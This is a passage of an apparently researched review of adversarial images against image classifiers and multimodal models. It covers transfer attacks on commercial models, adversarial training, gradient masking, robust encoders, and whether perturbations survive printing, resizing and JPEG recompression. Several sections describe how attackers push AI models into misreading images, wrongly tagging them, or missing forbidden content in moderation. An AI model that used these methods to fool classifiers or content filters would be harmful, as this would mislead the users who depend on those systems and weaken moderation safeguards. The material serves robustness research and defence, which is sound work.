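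The victim's encoder therefore also matters for transfer. LLaVA uses CLIP, as do the attacks in the table, and LLaVA v1.6 had the highest O-Attack success rate of all 24 victims. M-Attack fooled it 73.9% of the time, compared with an average of 47% for the other 13 models in its group. With O-Attack the rates were closer, at 95.5% and 81%. A related encoder seems to help the attacker, but a better attack depends on it less. LLaVA v1.6 is also older and relatively small, which may explain part of its weakness.

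Developers of commercial models seldom reveal which encoders they use. GPT-5.4 and Claude may contain something similar to CLIP, so the high success rates on them do not show that adversarial images transfer between unrelated encoders. InternVL-3.5 is more informative because the researchers could inspect it. Its late layers resembled those of the largest CLIP encoder, and O-Attack succeeded on 90.4% of the images. Encoders from different developers can evidently be similar enough for the attack to work.

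The choice of source model can also make an attack fail. The images that Springer and colleagues made with an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never worked on CLIP. An attacker who had used only ImageNet classifiers might have concluded that models trained on captions were safe. But a suitable source is not enough by itself, since COA also used a single version of CLIP as its source and almost never succeeded.

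These results apply only indirectly to dedicated tagging services. The tests of Google Cloud Vision described earlier date from 2018 to 2022, and Google may have changed its models since. The 73.1% success rate was measured on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, not on Rekognition, Amazon's tagger. The likely effect of an attack depends on the tagger's design. A tagger that compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of candidate words directly uses the embedding that these attacks manipulate, with no language model in between. If the attack moves a butterfly photo's embedding close to that of "cat", the tagger returns "cat". A classifier with a fixed list of labels may have learned quite different patterns, in which case the rates for multimodal models are a poor guide to how often it would fail.

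## Can training on adversarial images make a model resist them?

Adversarial training adds adversarial images, with their correct labels, to the images a model learns from. It makes classifiers much harder to fool but far from immune. Under a strong direct attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets practically every photo wrong, while the most resistant one listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets 75.28% right. Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on ordinary photos, and perturbations of another kind or size may still fool the model.

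### First attempts on digits

Szegedy and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in 2013. They kept a pool of adversarial digits, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. A small network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary test digits. Networks of that size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they perturbed the values inside the network, with a separate pool for each layer. All these error rates are for unaltered digits, so they don't measure resistance to adversarial images.

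The fast gradient sign method made larger experiments practical, and Goodfellow and colleagues built it into the loss itself:

J̃(x, y) = α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the original image, and the second is the loss on its adversarial version. Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives both the same weight. They recomputed the perturbations from the network's current parameters throughout training, since an image that fooled an earlier version of the network may not fool the current one.

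A linear classifier shows what the second term does. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The worst perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss therefore rises from ln(1 + exp(−m)) to ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)). If m = 3, ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 20, the attack reduces the margin to 1 and raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.31. Training can lower the loss by shrinking weights that contribute little or by widening the margin. The extra loss almost vanishes once the margin is wide enough, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights remains.

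In a deep network, the mixed loss cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The mixed loss also lowered the error rate on ordinary digits, from 1.14% to 0.78% in a network with 1,600 units per layer.

Training on random noise was not an effective substitute for training on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits in which every pixel went up or down at random by the maximum allowed amount, and another on digits whose pixels changed by random amounts up to that maximum. The networks' error rates on adversarial digits were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as without any such training. Random noise mostly cancels out, so few of the noisy digits were harder to classify than the originals.

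Adversarial images still transferred between the old network and the new one. Those made for the old network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, and those made for the new network fooled the old one 40.9% of the time. Attacking the new network directly succeeded only 17.9% of the time, which is odd because an attacker who can compute the victim's own gradient should do better than one using another network's. The difference is small, but later work on ImageNet found a much larger one and an explanation for it.

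### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry and colleagues set a stricter goal than resistance to one particular attack. They wanted to minimise the loss on the worst image that anyone could make within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, S for the set of permitted perturbations, and E for the average over photos x with labels y. The attacker chooses the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss on each photo, and the developer chooses the parameters that minimize the average of these maximum losses. If the loss is small for every permitted perturbation of a photo, none of them can change the label the model gives it, whatever method the attacker uses.

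One step of training runs in this order:

1. Take a batch of training photos with their correct labels.
2. For each photo, search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the current network's loss the most, using projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random starting point.
3. Add the perturbations to the photos, keep the correct labels, and compute how fast the average loss changes with each parameter.
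4. Move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and continue with the next batch.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes steps 3 and 4 as a formula:

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ)

where N is the number of photos in the batch, δᵢ* is the perturbation from step 2, and η sets the size of the step.

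Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which states that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs are not perfectly smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In practice, the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily during training.

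The finished network labelled 98.8% of ordinary digit images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest direct attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But digits are unusually easy to protect. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that converting every pixel to pure black or white gives similar resistance without adversarial training. An attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding restores both.

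Colour photos have no such shortcut. The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 45.8% under their strongest direct attack. They called its resistance significant but "still far from satisfactory".

They also found that resistance needs a large network. The decision boundary has to go around a whole box of permitted images for each photo, not just the photo itself, so its shape must be more complicated. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the ordinary task well. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial images, so for CIFAR-10 the researchers made the layers of a standard ResNet ten times wider.

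Seven-step PGD requires seven gradient computations before each parameter update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. For ImageNet, where the photos and networks are larger, early researchers instead used the single-step attack, which requires much less computation.

### Gradient masking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in this faster way. Their network resisted single-step attacks but not attacks with many steps. Since images from the many-step attacks transferred poorly, the researchers expected the network to be safe from attackers without access to it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a budget of 16 levels and found that such attackers could still fool the network.

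| Test | Ordinary Inception v3: errors | Adversarially trained Inception v3: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Direct attack, one step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One-step images transferred from other networks | 35.1% to 43.8% | 35.2% to 36.3% |
| Direct attack, random step first | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The network trained on adversarial images was almost as accurate under the direct one-step attack as it was on unaltered photos. But images made to attack other networks fooled it more often than images made to attack it. This is called gradient masking. Adversarial images that fool the network still exist, but its gradient is no longer a useful guide for finding them.

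Training can lower the loss on one-step images in two ways. The network may become resistant, or its loss may curve so sharply near each photo that the gradient there points in a direction that doesn't help an attacker. Suppose adding a pattern to a photo at a strength of 1 level lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.1, but adding it at 16 levels raises the loss to 3. The gradient describes only the first small change, so a one-step attack subtracts the pattern and fails. An attacker who uses the gradient of another network, whose loss has no such dip, adds the pattern and fools the trained network.

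Several measurements support this account. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached on ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The cosine between the one-step and iterated perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. The trained network's average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, so its loss was not simply flat.

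The attack in the last row of the table gets around the masking with only a random step and one gradient step. The random step uses half of the allowed change to move the image out of the misleading region, and the attack then computes the gradient there. On the trained network, this worked better than an attack with two gradient steps, which caused a 58.3% error rate, so a random first step was more useful than following the gradient at the original photo.

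Masking makes a direct attack an unreliable test of a defence, so Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to always try transferred images as well. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing defended models, makes this comparison automatically, with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between direct and black-box results.

### Training on images made for other models

Masking arises because the network that learns from the adversarial images also supplies the gradient for making them. Tramèr and colleagues separated the two roles with ensemble adversarial training. They took several trained networks and kept their parameters fixed. For each batch, they replaced half of the photos with one-step adversarial images made using either one of these fixed networks or the network in training. The network in training could not weaken the images from the fixed networks by distorting its own gradient.

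To test the result, the researchers used different networks as sources from those used in training. They ran 20 transferred attacks and recorded the highest error rate:

| Network | Unaltered photos | Direct attack, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
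| Inception v3, ensemble training with two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

With ensemble training, the worst transferred attack raised Inception ResNet v2's error rate by only 6.8 percentage points over its rate on unaltered photos. Adding a third fixed source for Inception v3 hardly helped against transferred images and made the direct attack more effective. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, not from the variety of sources. An attacker with full access could still easily fool the networks by using a random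 first step or many steps.

Their Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial images, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under the other participants' attacks. It scored 97.9% on the unaltered photos, which were deliberately chosen to be easy. All the attacks were transferred from other models, the kind of attack the method was meant to resist.

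Tramèr and colleagues also proved that if a network resists the attacks used in its training, its error rate against a future attack will be limited, provided the new attack is not much stronger on average. Later attacks were much stronger, so a defence that works against one year's transferred images can fail against another's. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) used four ordinary networks together to make adversarial images, then tested the images on those four and on three networks with ensemble adversarial training. The average success rate over all seven was above 98.6%. Even if the images fooled the four source networks every time, they must have fooled the three defended networks about 97% of the time.

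### Direct and transferred attacks compared

PGD training holds up better because it prepares the network for a stronger direct attack. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, transferred images did less harm than direct ones, as one would expect without masking:

| Source of the PGD images | Accuracy of the trained network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
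| A separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The network itself | 45.8% |

Attacks built on an ordinary network barely lowered the model's accuracy. Attacks built on a separate, adversarially trained copy lowered it far more, though still less than direct attacks did. Part of the difference between the last two rows arises because the attack built on the copy used seven steps and the direct attack used twenty. With seven steps, the direct attack left an accuracy of 50.0%.

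Adversarially trained networks are thus also useful to attackers, like the slightly robust source networks that Springer and colleagues used. Anyone can obtain one, because the software library that accompanies RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended classifiers, offers more than 80.

For a commercial tagger with secret parameters, accuracy under transferred attack is more relevant than accuracy under direct attack, and it is usually higher. Mądry and colleagues measured it at 64.2% in 2017 with a budget of 8 levels, but many of the strongest transfer attacks since then have used 16, so that figure may be too optimistic for a tagger today.

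### Robust accuracy by 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the *RobustBench* ranking because published claims about defences were hard to compare. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which is black-box. A model's robust accuracy is the share of photos it still labels correctly under these attacks. AutoAttack mainly tests resistance to direct attack. In earlier tests, it had given lower robust accuracy than researchers had reported for almost all of their own defences.

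The corrections could be large. In an early edition of the RobustBench ranking, from about late 2020, four published defences for CIFAR-10 labelled 89% to 94% of unaltered photos correctly but less than 2% of adversarial ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 44.04% of adversarial photos correctly, close to what they had measured themselves.

The best results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels have risen since then:

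| Network | Unaltered photos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2020 without extra data | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Best of 2020 with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Trained with 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Most robust model in *VanillaBench* | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The two networks from 2020 have the same design, so the extra data probably account for most of the 8.7-point difference. Size mattered less, since a much smaller network of the same family reached 62.76% with extra data, about three points below the large one. Robust accuracy rose further with the synthetic images. Two networks from 2023 that used 50 million of them, a thousand times the number of images in CIFAR-10's own training set, reached 71.07% and 70.69%, according to a copy of the ranking on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website.

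On ImageNet, the usual budget is only 4 levels. The 30 models Bunzel examined averaged 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% accuracy on unaltered photos. The best ImageNet score is about 64% according to Bunzel's chart captions, but this figure is less certain because the captions also give 64% as the highest value for CIFAR-10, while the text gives 75.28%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photos, the average robust accuracy was 32.12% at 8 levels.

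These models date from 2018 to 2024. Some newer methods build on networks that have already been adversarially trained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adjusts the strength of values inside such a network. It reports an improvement of about five points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a combination of attacks, again with a small loss of accuracy on unaltered photos.

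### What the resistance costs

Researchers usually report how accurate a defended model is on ordinary photos, but not how accurate it would have been without the defence. Bunzel estimated the difference for 184 defended models by comparing each with an undefended network of the same or a similar design. With the L∞ budgets given above, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, which is roughly one more mistake in every twelve ImageNet photos.

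About half of the matches were approximate because no accuracy was available for the exact design, but all 30 ImageNet matches were exact. Only two models in the collection did better than their undefended counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% accuracy, while the best undefended model of any design reached 91.0%.

The loss fits the theory of non-robust features, since a defended model has to give up fragile but useful patterns. It would also explain why more data help, because they give the model more chances to learn patterns that survive an attack.

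Protection can also fade quickly when an attack exceeds the budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network with a budget of 0.3. It resisted attacks within that budget well, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. This matters for taggers because an attacker can change pixels by more than the 4 or 8 levels the developer chose.

Changing the norm can have a similar effect. In a CIFAR-10 photo, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 127 levels, about 16 times as much as an L∞ budget of 8 allows. Training against many tiny changes doesn't guarantee resistance to one large change. *Auto-ART* therefore tests models from the CIFAR-10 ranking with attacks under three norms, and its developers claim that this reveals failures the usual test misses. Mądry and colleagues did find some protection across norms, as their digit network also resisted fairly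 large L2 perturbations.

### Robust encoders in multimodal models

Much of a multimodal model's weakness comes from its vision encoder, so a developer can replace the encoder with a more resistant one. Malik and colleagues compared several encoders in LLaVA, the open model family they had used for their attacks. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions, averaged over two sets of photos, and percentage accuracy for questions, averaged over four. The attack had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

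| Vision encoder and its training | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE: CLIP retrained on adversarial ImageNet photos | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16: adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H: adversarial training on captioned web images, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
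| AdvXLCLIP-L: adversarial training on captioned web images only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

FARE keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's original ones so it can replace CLIP in an existing model. Malik and colleagues argue that this limits FARE's robustness. ViT-B/16 resists attacks as a classifier, but it learned only ImageNet labels. A model that uses it describes pictures poorly even without an attack, and can barely answer questions about text in a photo.

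The best results came from AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained adversarially on a very large number of captioned images. It is as large as the ordinary CLIP encoder it replaces, so size does not explain the difference, and it performs almost as well on unaltered pictures. Even so, the attack halved its accuracy on questions and cut its caption score by more than half.

Malik and colleagues then extended adversarial training to the language part and the layer that connects it to the encoder. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised the scores under attack to 43.5 for captions and 30.2% for questions, but lowered the scores on unaltered pictures by 4.0 and 2.5 points. With ordinary CLIP, the same training made the results worse. The caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model failed completely under attack. The language part apparently can't learn to compensate for embeddings that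 an attacker can change almost at will.

Retraining the robust encoder along with the rest lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, presumably because the smaller second round of training damaged what the encoder had learned in the first.

None of these tests used transferred images. An attacker without access to the model would probably do less damage at the same budget, but the attack by Nie and colleagues on commercial models used 16 levels, twice the largest budget tested here. A robust encoder would be the most direct defense against that attack, but how well it would resist changes of 16 levels has not been measured.

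### Cleaning, detection and proof

Some defences try to remove the perturbation from the image instead of changing the classifier. The winner of the final round of the 2017 competition used a denoising network and averaged 95.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against one attack. Another team made random changes to each image before passing it to the network trained with ensemble adversarial training. This kept accuracy at 53.6% or higher against every attack in the competition.

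Adding random noise to input images can also protect a multimodal model without retraining. When Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its scores under attack rose from nearly zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The gain persisted when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the gradient over many noisy copies. It did not hold against an attacker with full access who adapted the attack to the whole defence, so the researchers recommend noise only against black-box attacks.

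Detectors are meant to recognise adversarial images and reject them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors caught nearly all AutoAttack images with a budget of 8 levels, and that gradient-based attacks seemed to become easier to detect at higher resolutions. Other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. An attacker who knows the detector can also try to avoid it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), a survey of defences, notes that many have failed against attackers who adapted to them. A service that refuses to tag suspicious photos also helps attackers who want their photos to go untagged.

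Certified defences aim to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The proof is simple for a linear classifier. If "dog" leads "cat" by 2 points and no permitted perturbation can shift the difference by more than 1.8, the label is safe from every attack within that budget, including ones nobody has invented. For a deep network, a program can calculate limits on how far the values in each layer can move, but these limits tend to become too loose to be useful after many layers. RobustBench accepts provably robust models in its ranking, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Tramèr and colleagues reviewed the early methods and found certificates for small perturbations of handwritten digits, but considered comparable guarantees for ImageNet out of reach.

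## What can adversarial images do to photo tagging in practice?

In most laboratory tests, the model receives exactly the pixel values that the attacker computed. An ordinary photo changes several times before it reaches a tagger. The phone saves it as a JPEG, a website may shrink, crop and compress it again, and the tagger resizes it to fit its input. These steps remove many fine perturbations, but coarser ones often survive. It is less clear that anyone would bother to compute them. The documented cases of people getting pictures past a classifier involve simple, visible tricks, and a search of recorded AI incidents, presented in 2023, found no attack that used computed perturbations.

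### Printing an image and photographing it

An attacker usually alters the file after the camera has saved it. Altering something that the camera will photograph, such as a poster, is harder, because the lens, the light and the angle change every pixel value. Kurakin and colleagues tested in 2016 whether perturbations survive this. They had full access to the victim, the Inception v3 classifier, and did nothing to prepare their perturbations for the camera. The test ran as follows:

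1. Compute adversarial versions of ImageNet photos.
2. Print them next to the originals on an ordinary office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet.
3. Photograph the sheets by hand with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead.
4. Use the QR codes to straighten each photo and cut out the individual pictures.
5. Classify the pictures.

The researchers measured a destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labelled correctly after they were photographed. An attack counted as successful if the classifier had labelled the original image correctly but mislabelled the adversarial file. A rate of 100% would mean that photographing the images had undone every successful attack.

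The researchers compared the fast gradient sign method, its iterated version, and an iterated attack that aims for the least likely label. Each row of the table covers about a hundred randomly chosen images, except in the last column. For that column, they selected only images that the attack had made the classifier mislabel with at least 80% confidence.

| Attack and budget | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photographed prints | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
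|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, 16 levels | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast method, 4 levels | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Iterated, 16 levels | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterated, 4 levels | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Least likely label, 16 levels | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely label, 4 levels | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on photographed prints of the unaltered pictures was between 64% and 80%. In the last row it was 76.8%, so the attack had almost no effect left.

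Photographing the prints reversed the attacks' ranking by strength. The attack that aimed at the least likely label was the strongest on the files and the weakest on the prints. Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterated attacks find subtler perturbations, which a camera destroys more easily. Selecting images that the model confidently misclassified helped the fast method but weakened the iterated attacks. The researchers suggest that the iterated attacks reach high confidence through precise combinations of pixel values that are lost in the photograph.

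A tagger that returns several tags would have made fewer serious mistakes. With the fast method at 16 levels, the correct label was missing from the classifier's top five for 32% of the photographed prints, compared with 8% for prints of the originals.

The researchers also tested some of the prints with a phone camera app that used a different model. The app recognised a print of a washer but mislabelled two adversarial versions of it. This showed that an adversarial image can still fool another model when seen through a camera, though the researchers did not measure how often this happens.

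### Shrinking and cropping

A phone photo may have 12 million pixels, while many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking the photo merges about 240 original pixels into each new one, most simply by averaging them. If a perturbation changes four neighbouring values by +8, −8, −8 and +8, the changes average to 0 and the perturbation disappears. If it raises all four by 8, the average also rises by 8, so a coarse pattern survives shrinking much better than a fine one. Cropping shifts the picture relative to the tagger's grid of pixels, which weakens patterns that depend on exact positions. Many transfer attacks randomly resize the image while computing the perturbation, which should also help it withstand these changes.

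*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a tool that alters photos so that AI image editors mistake them for forbidden content and refuse to edit them. In tests on 48 photos, the effect survived most everyday changes, including halving the picture's size and a simulated screenshot, which combined resizing, slight blur and JPEG compression. Cropping to a square, as social networks do for previews, weakened it most, but the alteration still worked 72% of the time against OpenAI's image generator. With so few photos, that figure could be off by more than ten percentage points, and an image editor's safety check may react differently from a tagger.

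The earlier tests on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision already include any resizing inside those services, since the researchers sent their files directly to the services. The tests do not include changes that a social network or messaging app makes to a photo before it is tagged. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* also cautions that such attacks work less well on cloud services than research papers suggest, and attributes this to several common mistakes in how researchers measure them.

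### Recompression

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each one as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, with rougher rounding for fine patterns because people hardly notice them. Suppose a perturbation adds a fine pattern at a strength of 6 to a block that had none of it. If JPEG stores that strength in steps of 20, it rounds 6 to 0 and removes this part of the perturbation. If it stores a coarser pattern in steps of 3, it preserves a change of 6.

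Rounding can also magnify a perturbation. If the block already contains the fine pattern at a strength of 8, JPEG would round it to 0. The perturbation raises the strength to 14, which JPEG rounds to 20, so a change of 6 becomes a change of 20. This is one reason compression disrupts an attack without reliably removing it.

In a separate test on 1,000 photos with a budget of 16 levels, Kurakin and colleagues applied simple changes to the adversarial files. Changing the brightness or contrast removed the adversarial effect from fewer than 5% of the images made with the fast and iterated methods, and from fewer than 20% of those that aimed at the least likely label. JPEG compression, blur and noise removed it more often, from up to 80% or 90% of the images in the iterated attacks. None of the changes removed it from every image.

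*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adversarial images survive JPEG compression, using 150 images for each of four attacks that query the target model and read its confidence scores. The attacks had to make a ResNet classifier label photos of cats "dog" while changing each colour value by at most about 25 levels (the L∞ budget). An image counted as surviving if compression lowered the confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

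| Attack | Median loss of confidence | Lost less than 0.3 | Survived (lost less than 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 89.3% | 18.7% |
| Square Attack | 0.50 | 26.7% | 15.3% |
| SimBA | 0.50 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.50 | 4.7% | 1.3% |

SimBA produced the altered camera photo that Google tagged with weapons, so Google might not have given those tags if a website had compressed the photo first. ECLIPSE, the researchers' own method, smooths its estimated gradients before using them, and the Square Attack adds large squares. Panebianco and colleagues think these two methods did better because their perturbations are coarser.

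Attackers can plan for compression. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) attributes older methods' weakness to their reliance on fine patterns, which JPEG filters out. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a tool for protecting photos from misuse, places its perturbation in coarse and medium patterns instead. Much of the perturbation's structure survived compression at quality 75 and even at 50.

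The order of compression and attack also matters. Evans, Jandu and colleagues tested both orders on CIFAR-100 in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026). They report that the fast method cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%, and that compressing the adversarial images raised it to 45.9%. The size of this recovery is uncertain, because one of their tables gives 10.0% instead of 23.4% for the attack alone. When they compressed the photos before attacking them, accuracy was slightly lower than when they attacked uncompressed photos, at 19.5% instead of 22.8% for a budget of about 10 levels.

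Evans and colleagues explain that compression brings the decision boundary closer to a photo by discarding information. This applies to nearly every phone photo, since the camera compresses it before an attacker can alter it. If a website then compresses the altered file again, the picture is subject to the effects of compression both before and after the alteration.

Very strong compression does not solve the problem, because it causes mistakes of its own. In tests by Evans and colleagues, JPEG alone lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.1% to 66.3%. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found a similar trade-off in programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Light compression slightly improved their results on adversarial images, but the benefit disappeared as compression increased. *Toward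 Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed pictures of faces much further, to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. With standard formats, smaller files kept less of the perturbation, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in nearly every test.

### The tagger's threshold

To add a false tag, the attacker has to raise its confidence far enough above the tagger's threshold that it stays there after compression. Suppose an attack raises "dog" to 65% on a tagger with Amazon's default threshold of 55%. If recompression lowers the confidence by 15 points, the median loss for ECLIPSE, the tag ends at 50% and the tagger drops it. To remove a true tag, the attacker has to keep its confidence below the threshold even after compression restores some of it. If an attack lowers "boat" from 90% to 30% and compression restores 15 points, "boat" stays hidden at 45%.

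A bigger margin does not always help, as the photographed prints showed. Testing images before publishing them is more dependable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, point out that attackers can do this through a paid interface or a private social media account. If each image has an 18.7% chance of surviving compression, five independent attempts would give a 64% chance that at least one survives. Compression therefore protects better against an attacker who has a single chance with a particular photo than against one who can keep trying.

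### What a wrong or missing tag leads to

In a photo app, tags determine which photos a search finds. If a photo of a boat lacks the tag "boat", its owner has to find it by date or by scrolling. A false tag makes a photo appear in searches where it doesn't belong. For a single photo, either error is a nuisance and looks like an ordinary tagging mistake.

Wrong descriptions can matter more to blind people. Facebook has used image recognition since 2016 to produce descriptions that screen readers read aloud. A sighted user who reads "dog" under a picture of skiers will notice the mistake, but a blind user often has no other information about the picture. None of the studies discussed here tested descriptions of adversarial images with blind users, so there is no measure of how often they would be misled.

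Zhang and colleagues studied users who can see the picture but trust the model's judgement, such as people on the social network X who ask the chatbot Grok whether an image is genuine. The attacker publishes a picture that looks normal to readers but that the model interprets as something else, and the model bases its answer on that misreading. Hundreds of attempts to make six commercial models confuse one person with another or overlook forbidden content had success rates ranging from 22% to 100%.

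Zhang and colleagues explored the limits of such attacks by imagining an attacker who fully controls what a model sees. Even this attacker could not make a model with access to current news announce a celebrity's death, because the model would find no confirmation. But the attacker could publish a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, make the model see a photo of Elon Musk, and ask "who is it?". The model would answer "Elon Musk", and readers would combine the answer with the headline. A tagger only labels what is in the picture and checks nothing against outside knowledge, so such an attacker could make it produce any tag it is able to give.

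Platforms also use image classifiers for moderation. Besides tagging pictures, Google Cloud Vision rates how likely they are to contain sexual, violent or other sensitive content. An attack can make the classifier miss a forbidden picture, which then stays online, or flag a harmless one, which the platform then blocks. *MIRAGE* deliberately causes harmless pictures to be flagged.

Tags may also become training data. Xie and colleagues examined whether multimodal models could replace people in labelling photos for new taggers. If an adversarial image fools such a model, the new tagger learns from an altered photo paired with the attacker's label. Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of pairs in their relabelling experiment. A few such pairs among millions would probably change little, but many could make the new tagger depend more on fragile patterns.

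### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

The best-documented attackers of image classifiers made changes that people could clearly see. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about 4 million images from two Chinese platforms and found more than 4,000 sexual pictures that advertisers had distorted to get past automatic filters. The advertisers did not need to hide the distortions, as long as customers could still recognise the pictures. The researchers counted only images that passed at least one of the four filters they tried, which included Google's and Clarifai's. Over a third of these images passed all four. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack that used nearly invisible perturbations.

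*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the normal pattern, because attackers choose the easiest method that works, and simple tricks usually work. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems, and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

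They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most looked different from anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

They also count the human effort an attack takes, which research papers seldom do. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attackers' working time.

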